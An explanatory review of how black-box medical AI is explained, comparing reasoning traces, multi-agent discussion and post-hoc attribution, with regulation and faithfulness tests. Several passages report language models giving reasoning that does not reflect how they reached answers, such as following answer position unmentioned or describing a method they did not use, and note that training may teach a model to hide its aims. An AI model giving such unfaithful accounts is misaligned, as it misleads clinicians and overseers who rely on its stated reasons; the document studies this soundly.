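# Explaining black-box medical AI: reasoning traces, multi-agent discussion and post-hoc attribution compared

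## Black-box medical models and three ways of explaining them

Hospitals use machine-learning software to estimate which patients will deteriorate, to mark suspicious areas on scans and, increasingly, to answer clinical questions in ordinary language. Developers build this software by running a training program over past cases rather than writing its rules by hand. The program adjusts a large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the recorded outcomes. The resulting model may be accurate, but it is a *black box* if its users, and often its makers, cannot tell from the parameters why a patient received a particular answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret, and a hospital can face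 both problems at once.

Doctors want reasons because an output without them is hard to act on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the hypothetical example of a pathology report that contains only the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Reasons matter even when a model has a good accuracy record, because it may rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the answer in the data without being a medical reason for it. The review describes models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays that relied on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. This shortcut fails in patients who have no drain yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

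### What the models take in and put out

The example here is an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery. Her temperature is 38.4 °C, her pulse 118, her breathing rate 24 and her systolic blood pressure 92. She has become confused. Her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, is 3.1 mmol/L, and her platelet count is normal. The ward team suspects sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs.

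A *clinical prediction model* takes in a row of such values, called features, and outputs a probability, such as a 78% risk of sepsis. Some prediction models are not black boxes. A simple score multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results, so a doctor can check it on paper. Rudin argues that with well-structured data of this sort, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones. Many developers nonetheless use deep neural networks or large collections of decision trees, in which the effect of the lactate value may depend on every other value in the row, so there is no single weight for lactate that anyone could look up.

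An *image classifier* takes the brightness values of the pixels in a scan, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a label or a probability, such as a 64% chance of pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A single pixel has no clinical meaning and the numbers in the middle layers are unlabelled, so a radiologist could not recognise any of them as "fluid in the left lower lobe".

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, describes these older systems as mapping inputs directly to outputs, with little support for reasoning in several steps. A *large language model* takes in text, such as nursing notes and a question, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It adds one fragment, then repeats the calculation on the lengthened text. Unlike a risk score or an image classifier, a language model will write out reasons when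 a user asks for them. But it generates those reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that they describe how it produced its answer.

### Three explanations of one alert

A doctor on call who wants to know why the software points to sepsis may get a reasoning trace, a discussion between multiple AI agents, or a post-hoc attribution, depending on the system.

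The simplest for her to read is a *chain of thought*, step-by-step text that a language model writes on the way to its answer. For this patient it might run as follows:

> The patient has a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. She had bowel surgery two days ago, so a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel is a likely source of infection. The lactate suggests poor circulation. There is no sign of bleeding. Sepsis is the most likely diagnosis.

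Taken at face value, a medical model's chain of thought shows the sequence of considerations that led to its diagnosis. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, popularised chain-of-thought prompting as a way to get better answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions by showing the model a few worked examples. They also described the chain as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how it *might* have reached an answer, but said that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. Later authors have often dropped this caveat. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 papers on the technique and found that 14 of the 35 medical ones based their method or their safety case on the chain being a true account of the model's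 reasoning.

*Multi-agent discussion* gives the doctor a transcript of a conversation between several instances of a language model, often the same model under different instructions. Each instance plays a member of a clinical team. The "surgeon" proposes a leak from the bowel. The "cardiologist" objects that a heart attack could also explain the pulse and the blood pressure, then withdraws the objection after an exchange about the fever. Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) described an early medical version, *MedAgents*, with five stages: choose the specialties, collect an analysis from each, merge the analyses into a report, revise the report until every role approves it or the permitted rounds run out, and derive the answer from the report. They wrote that role-play and discussion gave their system "enhanced faithfulness and interpretability". The transcript shows which diagnoses competed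 and how the group settled its disagreements. It records the messages exactly, but each message is language-model output, so the reason the "cardiologist" gave way is as hidden as the reason for any other sentence the model writes.

*Post-hoc attribution* needs no written reasoning. After the model has produced its output, a separate calculation gives each part of the input a score for its contribution. For a prediction model the result is a list of scored features. Suppose that the average patient on the ward has a predicted risk of 12%. The list for this woman accounts for the distance between 12% and 78%:

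| Feature | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Lactate 3.1 mmol/L | +24 |
| Systolic blood pressure 92 | +17 |
| Breathing rate 24 | +12 |
| Pulse 118 | +9 |
| Temperature 38.4 °C | +6 |
| Age 71 | +3 |
| Normal platelet count | −5 |

SHAP, a widely used family of methods, produces such lists from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the contributors. LIME, another common method, hides parts of the input, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the changes. For an image, the scores usually appear as a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the scan.

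An attribution is meant to show how much each input moved this output. The 24 points for lactate describe the model and do not show whether treating the lactate would help the patient. The scores also do not show how the model used an input. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, for which the heat map supporting "husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute".

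The methods apply to different systems, so they are not interchangeable. A sepsis model built from decision trees does not produce a chain of thought. If a vendor adds a language model to explain the sepsis model's risk score in writing, the explanation comes from a second model, which may have no access to how the first calculated the score.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

"Good explanation" can mean several things, and most of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to keep them apart. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg treat usefulness as separate from both. An explanation is *useful* if it helps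 the reader do her task better, which for a doctor means making better decisions.

A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless to the doctor. The vendor of the sepsis model could print every parameter and multiplication that led to 78%, but she could do nothing with the printout at three in the morning. Rudin makes the general point that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Agent transcripts can have a milder form of this problem. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Within the MDT Room* that the usual long, linear discussion logs do little to help clinicians inspect the reasoning.

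An explanation that is convincing but false is dangerous. Suppose the sepsis model has learned mainly from *when* staff order a lactate test, since a test ordered in the middle of the night usually means that a nurse is already worried. The accompanying paragraph instead cites fever, blood pressure and a possible leak. The doctor agrees with all of it, and it is medically sound, but none of those factors produced the alert. She now believes that the software has independently confirmed her suspicion, when it has only picked up the nurse's. The radiology review considers such an explanation more worrying than a faithful one that looks wrong, because no one can tell it from a genuine explanation by looking. The latter can even be welcome, since a heat map that highlights the chest drain looks absurd to a radiologist but shows her exactly what is wrong with the model.

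Last, an unfaithful explanation can help. Jacovi and Goldberg give a deliberately silly example, adapted here to medicine. A system highlights parts of the patient's notes as its "reasons". It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Doctors would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would catch more errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A less contrived case is the sentence "There is no sign of bleeding" in the chain of thought above. Even if that sentence played no part in producing the answer, it could prompt the doctor to check the surgical drain, find it full of blood and call the surgeon, which may save the patient.

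When a product evaluation asks clinicians whether the explanations make sense, it measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness at all, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether doctors make better decisions with the explanation tests usefulness, but the comma example shows that this does not establish faithfulness either.

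Comparing outputs does not establish whether an explanation is faithful. A simple stand-in model may reproduce nearly all of a black box's predictions while relying on different features. In Rudin's criminal justice example, a stand-in that used race could imitate a model that used only age and criminal history, because race is correlated with them in the data. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests nevertheless rely on the assumption that two models with similar predictions reason in similar ways.

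Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, users cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks developers should instead build models that people can follow. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is practically unattainable, but they conclude that researchers should measure it by degrees, for a given model, task or kind of input. They add that a model designed to be interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other. Barez and colleagues set a standard that a short text could in principle meet. It must identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but it need not put every internal calculation into words. They doubt that current chains of thought meet this standard. A language model does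 many things in parallel, such as recalling a memorised fact while also computing the result, and a single line of text can follow at most one of these routes. Much of the evidence for this parallel processing comes from smaller models. The graded view seems more workable for medicine, where many black boxes are already in use, provided that the vendor has measured how faithful the explanations are.

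### Trace, summary and visible response

With language models, "the model's reasoning" may refer to three different texts. Developers train current *reasoning models* to write at length before they reply, and the *reasoning trace* is the full chain of thought from that stage. The *visible response* is the reply that the user sees, including any reasons given in it. The company that runs the model may also supply a *summary* of the trace.

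When a model can be downloaded by anyone, its reasoning trace can be inspected. One example is OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose format is shown in the blog post *what is reasoning*. The model writes its trace and answer as one stream of text, with special markers dividing it into an "analysis" channel and a "final" channel. The large commercial services provide summaries instead. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and many Claude models omit it unless the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request, while Google returns "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts" separately from the answer.

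An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how much a model's answer can differ from the summary of its reasoning. Asked for the capital of France, the model replies with one sentence naming Paris. The summary is a paragraph about whether to add a hint of the city's charm, ending with a decision to keep the answer brief.

A doctor who reads "I suspect sepsis because of the lactate and the recent surgery" in a chat window is reading the model's visible response. That response may differ from the summary of the model's reasoning, which another model may have written. The summary may differ from the reasoning trace, and the trace may not accurately reflect the model's computation. Until someone has also tested the summaries in a commercial product, the doctor can conclude little about them from an experiment on the raw traces of a downloadable model.

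Most such experiments use multiple-choice exam questions, especially those in MedQA. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) compiled this dataset from professional medical board exams. It includes 12,723 questions in English, many of them short patient cases with a handful of possible answers. The score is the share of correct choices, so researchers can easily see whether changing the question or the written reasoning changes the answer. However, the review *Critique of impure reason* points out that this kind of accuracy gives limited insight into how a model reached its answer.

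## Deciding what an explanation must do in clinical use

Before anyone tests an explanation, someone has to write down who will read it, what that person must decide, and what the explanation is for. For the sepsis alert, the reader is the doctor on call, who must decide whether to examine the woman now and start antibiotics. The explanation is meant to help her notice when the alert is wrong. The hospital's safety committee might look at the same list of scored features, but it has months and thousands of past patients to work with, and it must decide whether to switch the software on at all. The list may be nearly useless for that decision even if it helps the doctor.

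### Four purposes

A doctor at the bedside has perhaps two minutes, so anything that helps her spot a wrong alert quickly is useful. Suppose the lactate of 3.1 came from a sample taken during the operation two days ago. If the screen shows the time next to the value, she can see the problem without knowing how the model weighed it. An explanation used to check a single recommendation therefore only has to be useful. But anything the screen says about the model must still be true, or she may mistake the alert for an independent second opinion. If a vendor cannot show that the listed values led to the alert, it would do better to display them without the word "because".

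An explanation used to look for shortcuts or bias before deployment must be faithful. The committee wants to know whether the model relies on the hour of the lactate test, or on a proxy for race or income, and an explanation that was only plausible would hide either. Even a faithful explanation needs an expert reader. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that developers can remove race from the inputs but leave behind proxies for it, such as a particular health condition, that nobody can reliably identify. The committee can also look for shortcuts without an explanation, by changing a suspected cue and watching the output, or by measuring accuracy separately in patients who lack the cue. But these tests require the committee to suspect the cue first, and a faithful explanation can reveal cues that nobody had thought of.

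A patient who asks why she is getting antibiotics wants the doctor's reasons for the decision. If the doctor acted for these reasons, a complete answer would be "Your blood pressure is low, you are confused, and we think the join in your bowel may be leaking," along with the fact that software raised the alarm. The answer has to be honest about the doctor's reasoning and useful to the patient, who may want to refuse treatment or ask for another opinion. It need not describe how the model computed its score unless the doctor had no other reason to act or the patient suspects that the score treated her unfairly.

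After a patient is harmed, an investigator has to establish the causes and therefore needs a faithful account of how the model produced its output. Much of that account can come from records. If the hospital has kept the exact inputs, the model version and the output, the investigator can rerun a risk model with a different lactate value and see how the output changes. This is harder with a commercial language model, because the provider may have retired the version or may withhold the reasoning trace, and the model may not return the same text twice. The investigator also needs the explanation the doctor saw, even if it was wrong, because it is evidence of what the doctor was told.

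Plain records can show how often clinicians overturn an AI's decisions, even when the model is a black box. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on health AI policy, gives Texas figures from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves treatment before paying for it. The AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, which means they overturned more than half of the software's non-approvals. The figures do not show why the software held those requests back.

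### Whether accuracy can be enough

All of this assumes that a hospital needs explanations. The philosopher Alex London disputed that in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that proven accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain a result. Some of his premises are stronger than others.

The argument for putting accuracy first starts from the premise that medicine aims to make patients better. On this view, an explanation is valuable mainly as a means to better outcomes, so a hospital that rejects the more accurate system for the sake of an explanation harms its patients. Prince and colleagues partly agree. They describe the choice as one between transparency and benefit to the patient, and deny that transparency should always take priority. They add that a more accurate forecast can itself serve a patient's autonomy, because it lets her choose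 in line with her values. The premise leaves out cases in which people are owed reasons whatever the outcome, such as a dispute over ending treatment.

London also observed that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Prince and colleagues extend the point to doctors, who may be unable to say how they reached a judgement and may supply a rationale afterwards. A doctor can at least answer follow-up questions, examine the patient again and take responsibility, as the usual reply points out, but this concerns accountability more than insight into the doctor's reasoning.

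The drug analogy has a more serious weakness, which is that a model's accuracy varies between hospitals, while an aspirin tablet is the same everywhere. The collapsed-lung models that relied on the chest drain would have scored well wherever most of the patients already had drains. Prince and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They want local data and local validation because most training data for medical AI are in English and come from US clinics. Accuracy can therefore be enough only in hospitals where someone has measured it.

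Critics have the most trouble with the premise that a good explanation is poor evidence that something works. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. The reasoning seemed sound because extra beats predict sudden death. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths. An AI explanation that makes equally good physiological sense deserves the same suspicion.

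London concluded from this that careful testing can establish reliability when the mechanism is unknown. Much depends on what the tests measure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case in which researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model, a readable set of rules, included the rule that asthma *lowers* the risk. The rule was correct for the data because the hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used such predictions to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. An accuracy test on the same records would not have revealed the problem, which the researchers caught because they could read one of the models.

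London's answer to this was that hospitals should restrict each system to the specific task it has been validated for. Predicting death under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs a bed. A trial of the second task would have revealed the asthma rule only after exposing patients to it, whereas a faithful explanation reveals the rule without that risk.

London and Rudin also disagree about whether clinicians must choose between accuracy and explanation. London assumed that the most powerful methods are more accurate but harder to explain. If Rudin is right that simple models often do as well on structured data, a hospital choosing a sepsis score can frequently have both.

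The argument is strong enough to reject a blanket ban on unexplained models in hospitals. A system can be worth having without an explanation if it makes one well-defined prediction, the outcomes are known within days, and it has a good record on local patients in its intended use. The committee still has to check whether the system relies on shortcuts, to know whether that record will last. The argument also helps little when people disagree about what the right outcome is.

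### A contested decision: futile treatment

Suppose the woman with suspected sepsis gets worse. Three weeks later she is on a ventilator, her kidneys have failed, and a model estimates her chance of leaving hospital alive at 2%. The team wants to stop treatment because they consider it futile, and her daughter objects.

Prince and colleagues, who reviewed the ethics of such disputes, distinguish two main senses of "futile". A treatment is quantitatively futile when its chance of a net benefit is too low, and qualitatively futile when the life it would preserve is too poor. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a treatment is futile in either sense. Somebody still has to decide whether 2% is too low, and they consider any such cut-off arbitrary, whether 1% or 0.01%, because a patient may reasonably accept very long odds when the alternative is certain death. This patient can no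 longer say whether she would accept life on dialysis, and her daughter is an uncertain guide, because relatives and other surrogates misjudge a patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases.

Even the forecast is harder to validate here than elsewhere, because a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that would have kept the patient alive. In an invented example, a model predicts that 100 patients will die. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of them, and all 90 die. They continue treating the other ten, and three survive. The records show 97 deaths, so the model appears 97% accurate. But if the ten were typical, about 27 of the 90 would have lived with continued treatment. A model trained on those records will become even more confident. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking separately at patients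 who received treatment despite a bad forecast. The second approach is more informative, but such patients are few and doctors did not choose them at random.

Opacity is especially harmful in these disputes. According to the review, a common cause is that doctors are not open about their real reason for stopping treatment, and some call a treatment futile when it is too expensive or the bed is needed for someone else. A score that no one can question would make such reasons easier to hide. Prince and colleagues still do not rule out black boxes here. They hold that AI must be at least as accurate as the alternatives, that accuracy alone never justifies its use, and that doctors or courts must keep the final responsibility. They also warn that the software may add a third opinion to a dispute between two sides.

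That position seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't say what the daughter should be told. She needs to know the forecast, how often such forecasts proved wrong in patients whose treatment continued, who set the threshold, and whether cost or the shortage of beds influenced the decision. Only the forecast comes from the model. The model's inner workings matter mostly to the hospital's committee, which should find out beforehand whether the 2% reflects her physiology or the hospital's past habit of giving up on patients like her.

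### What the rules require

The US and EU provisions below call for information about a system, mostly in general. None of them requires a vendor to show that an explanation matches the model's computation.

US law comes closest to requiring an explanation in a 2016 exemption, by which Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must enable a professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (statute quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy), so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves software that meets all the criteria unregulated and treats the rest as devices. A vendor can therefore sell a model even if nobody can review the basis for its recommendations, provided that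 it satisfies the rules for devices.

The FDA's current reading is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier. Such guidance sets out the agency's thinking and is not binding. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the professional should see relevant facts about her patient, including what is unknown. A vendor could supply all of this without knowing why the model gave this woman 78%.

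The sepsis alert probably cannot use the exemption anyway. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) reports the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions may not leave room for independent review, and notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical". Treating a confused patient with a blood pressure of 92 would surely count. An X-ray classifier does not meet the first criterion, however well it explains its output, because it analyses medical images, according to the training provider CITI Program. The exemption suits less urgent uses, such as a tool that suggests a drug for a doctor to consider at her desk. For these uses, Hooper Lundy notes that the FDA will now tolerate software that offers a single appropriate recommendation, where it used to expect a list. A doctor with no alternatives to compare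 depends more on the basis the software gives for its recommendation.

A second set of US rules will soon require less. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified products that supply a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's essay lists what these cover, including who built and funded the tool, what data it learned from, its known risks, its validation and the plan for monitoring it. In October 2026 ONC issued a rule, known as HTI-5, that abolishes this duty and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so both duties still apply in early December.

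ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the attributes during care, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal non-discrimination rules. When it first proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Most public commenters on the removal opposed it, and some objected that the attributes' true readers were hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. ONC had in effect judged the attributes by their use at the bedside, although they were meant for checks before deployment. Removing them takes away no patient-level explanation, because they never explained individual alerts. Hospitals do lose the automatic supply of facts that would help them look for shortcuts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to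 write the 31 items into their purchase contracts.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to the tendency to over-trust it, and overriding it. An attribution or a written rationale could help a developer comply with either article, but neither sets a test for whether the explanation is true.

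Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions that significantly affect a person and involve an AI use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage or determining eligibility for public healthcare services. Most diagnostic software is instead classed as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification. A patient with a ward sepsis alert or an AI-read scan would therefore generally have no claim under Article 86.

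EU data protection law comes closer to requiring faithful explanations. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that people have a right to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. But the right covers fully automated decisions, so it usually doesn't apply when a doctor reviews an alert before deciding.

The Act originally applied its high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should check the amended text for the date that binds its vendor, since many summaries still list the original dates.

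### A specification for the sepsis alert

The law does not settle whether an explanation must be faithful, so a hospital that wants faithful explanations has to ask for them. The specification below is for the invented sepsis alert, a decision-tree model that scores adult surgical patients every hour. Its user is the doctor on call, who must decide whether to examine the patient within 30 minutes and start treatment. The screen shows the risk, the five inputs with the highest contribution scores, the time of each measurement, and any missing inputs. The pass marks are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own before seeing any results.

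| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The alert is accurate here | Run it silently on six months of the hospital's own patients, with separate results by age, sex and ethnic group | Finds at least as many sepsis cases as the current warning score in every group, with no more false alarms |
| The inputs shown are the inputs used | Compare 200 alerts with the patients' records | Every value and time matches |
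| The contribution scores are faithful | Set the top-scored input to the ward average and recompute the risk, then do the same for the fifth-scored input | The top-scored input moves the risk more in 95% of 500 alerts |
| The model does not rely on staff suspicion | Change the hour of the lactate order and leave all else alone | Risk moves by less than 3 points in 95% of 500 alerts |
| The explanation improves decisions | Give doctors past cases with or without it, at random, a third of them with wrong alerts | Doctors with the explanation follow fewer wrong alerts and dismiss no more correct ones |
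| Patients get the real reasons | Review 100 notes of patients treated after an alert | At least 95 record the alert and the doctor's own grounds for treatment |
| Investigators can reconstruct an alert | Rerun 50 old alerts from the stored inputs and model version | All 50 give the original risk, and the log holds the screen as the doctor saw it |

The vendor repeats the tests of the model and its contribution scores after every update. An alert that fails only the faithfulness test can still go live if the hospital hides the contribution scores and keeps the measurements on the screen. The doctors' experiment must then be repeated with the new display. The hospital does not use an alert that fails on local accuracy or turns out to depend on the hour when the lactate test was ordered, even if the doctors like its explanations.

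## Testing whether a written reasoning trace drives the answer

Suppose the hospital also lets its doctors ask a language model questions. The doctor on call enters the notes of the woman with suspected sepsis, and the model writes a few sentences about her fever, her lactate and a possible leak before it answers "sepsis". If the model would have given that answer no matter what it wrote first, the sentences are *decorative reasoning*. They may still be a good argument for sepsis, but the doctor cannot take them as a sign that the model reached its answer by sound reasoning, or that it will do so for the next patient.

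### Three tests

A tester can check for decorative reasoning without access to the model's parameters by editing the question, for example by changing the woman's temperature from 38.4 °C to 36.8 °C, and reading the new reasoning and answer. If the reasoning still lists a fever, it does not follow the case in the prompt. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) made prompt editing well known as a test, though outside medicine. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the written explanations never mentioned the position.

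The tester can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning. She cuts the model's written trace short, deletes a sentence or inserts an error, then has the model continue from there to an answer. Suppose she changes "The lactate suggests poor circulation" to "The lactate is normal". If the model still answers "sepsis" as often as before, that sentence was not driving the answer.

An even simpler test is to have the model answer many questions both with and without writing out its reasoning, and compare the accuracy.

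In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) both corrupted and removed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, where the model would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning.

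Comparing accuracy alone can miss this influence. Reasoning raised the score on a set of logic questions by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the written steps more than in any other set except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra computing time without content, and accuracy did not improve. They warned that no single test can establish that a chain is faithful, because each test rules out only one way it could be unfaithful.

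### The argument that chains are not explanations

Barez and colleagues build a general argument from such findings. They require a chain to name every important cause of the answer and to include only steps that affect it. They also look for sound logic, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning truthfully.

They find published cases that violate each of these conditions. Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it solved 36 + 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That method does give 95, but the description omits a route the model used. In another example, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without comment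 and gets the perimeter right. Using the 16 it had written would have given a different answer.

Models work along several routes at once, so a single written step may not affect the answer. If a tester deletes the step "12 × 12 = 144" from a chain about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has memorised the fact. A medical model could likewise recognise a familiar exam case from its overall pattern, yet write as if it had deduced the answer from the lactate level. The paper concludes that developers can keep using chains to communicate and to monitor models, but should not present one as an explanation in a critical field without testing it and reporting the result.

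Defenders of chains reply that a hard problem may take more steps than a model can carry out internally, so the written text becomes part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks, which is why they want tests for each task rather than a general verdict. To the reply that people rationalise too, Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, that training may teach a model to hide its aims, and that researchers may be able to inspect a model's internals in ways they can't inspect a person's. The point about documents is less convincing in medicine, where a doctor can check much of a chain against the patient's record. But confirming a stated finding in the record doesn't show that the finding produced the answer.

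The tests can also mislead when a trace contains more support for the answer than it needs. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis from fever, low blood pressure, confusion and a raised lactate would keep her diagnosis if someone crossed out the fever, although the fever was one of her reasons. Deleting one step at a time can therefore make a step look irrelevant when the model did rely on it. Deleting or altering a step can make an irrelevant one look important too, because the edited trace may be text the model would never have written, and the model may change its answer only because the text is odd.

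### An audit of 14 models on medical questions

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest medical version of these tests described here. They generated about 364,000 reasoning chains from 14 models, using 200 questions from each of four medical question sets, including MedQA. They made 30 types of edit, 17 to the reasoning and 13 to the question. The question edits removed a sentence, changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, reversed a word such as "mild", changed a time phrase or added an irrelevant fact.

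In one case, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered that acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness. Xu and colleagues then changed "acute" to "chronic". The new chain still discussed acute mountain sickness, and the answer stayed the same.

They scored each edit of age or sex, negation or severity in two ways: whether the new chain contained the changed detail, and whether the final answer changed. The results for 10,615 edits across the 11 open models were:

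| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contains the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not contain it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues call the 72.9% figure the *Chain-Decoupling Rate*. The rate ranged from 26% for Meditron-7B to 96% for BioMistral-7B, whose chains were only about 21 words long. An automated word-matching rule decided whether a chain contained the new detail, but it often counted unrelated phrases as matches. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with a language model that judged meaning, which gave a rate of 74.3%.

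The 72.9% rate measures how often the reasoning fails to reflect a change in the case, but some of that reasoning may still be accurate. A chain that discusses acute illness when the question asks about chronic illness is clearly wrong. But if an edit changes a man to a woman in a question about which antibiotic treats pneumonia, and sex played no part in the model's answer, a chain that omits sex is accurate and still counts as decoupled. Changes of age or sex probably made up more than half of the scored edits, judging by how often each edit could be applied, so the rate does not show how often the reasoning is false.

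The 16.6% is smaller but more worrying. It is the share of cases in which the answer changed but the reasoning did not contain the detail that Xu and colleagues had changed. These make up about 85% of the cases in which the answer changed, which were 19.5% of the total. Some of these changes were probably noise, since adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, changed between 17% and 72% of answers in the nine open models not trained for reasoning. Whatever caused the answer to change, a doctor who compared the two reasoning traces would usually not have found the cause in them.

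#### Corrupting and dropping the medical reasoning

Corrupting the reasoning chain barely affected accuracy. Xu and colleagues averaged the effects of cutting a chain in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting a neutral sentence and swapping two steps. The median change across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. GPT-4o stayed at 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 82%. The largest drop was 4.1 points, in OpenBioLLM-8B.

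This is better evidence of decorative reasoning than the decoupling rate, because it intervenes on the reasoning itself. But accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. Cutting the chain short changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, whereas replacing words with synonyms changed almost none, so its answers depended to some extent on the content of its chains. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 30% and 23%, which looks more like a general sensitivity to changes in the chain.

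The corruption was also mild. Changing a number by one or two may not matter in a chain about which drug to choose, and a model given half a chain still has the question and can regenerate the missing half. None of the edits inserted a confident but false medical statement, such as that the woman with suspected sepsis had a normal lactate.

When Xu and colleagues dropped the reasoning, the nine open models not trained for reasoning did about as well or better, with a median gain of 0.4 points. Xu and colleagues count this as further evidence that the chains don't affect the answers. That follows for Gemma-2-9B, whose score moved by less than a point, but not for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 12.1 points lower when it reasoned in writing. Unless the longer replies merely caused formatting errors, the written steps must have changed many of its answers, mostly for the worse. Dropping the reasoning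 tests whether a chain improves the score, but a chain that lowers the score can affect the answers just as much.

#### The clinicians' check

Changing a word such as "severe" to "mild" may or may not change a question's correct answer, so two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions without knowing which model had answered them. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician saw a clear change in the correct answer. Keeping the same answer after such an edit is therefore usually not an error, which supports Xu and colleagues' decision to examine the reasoning chains.

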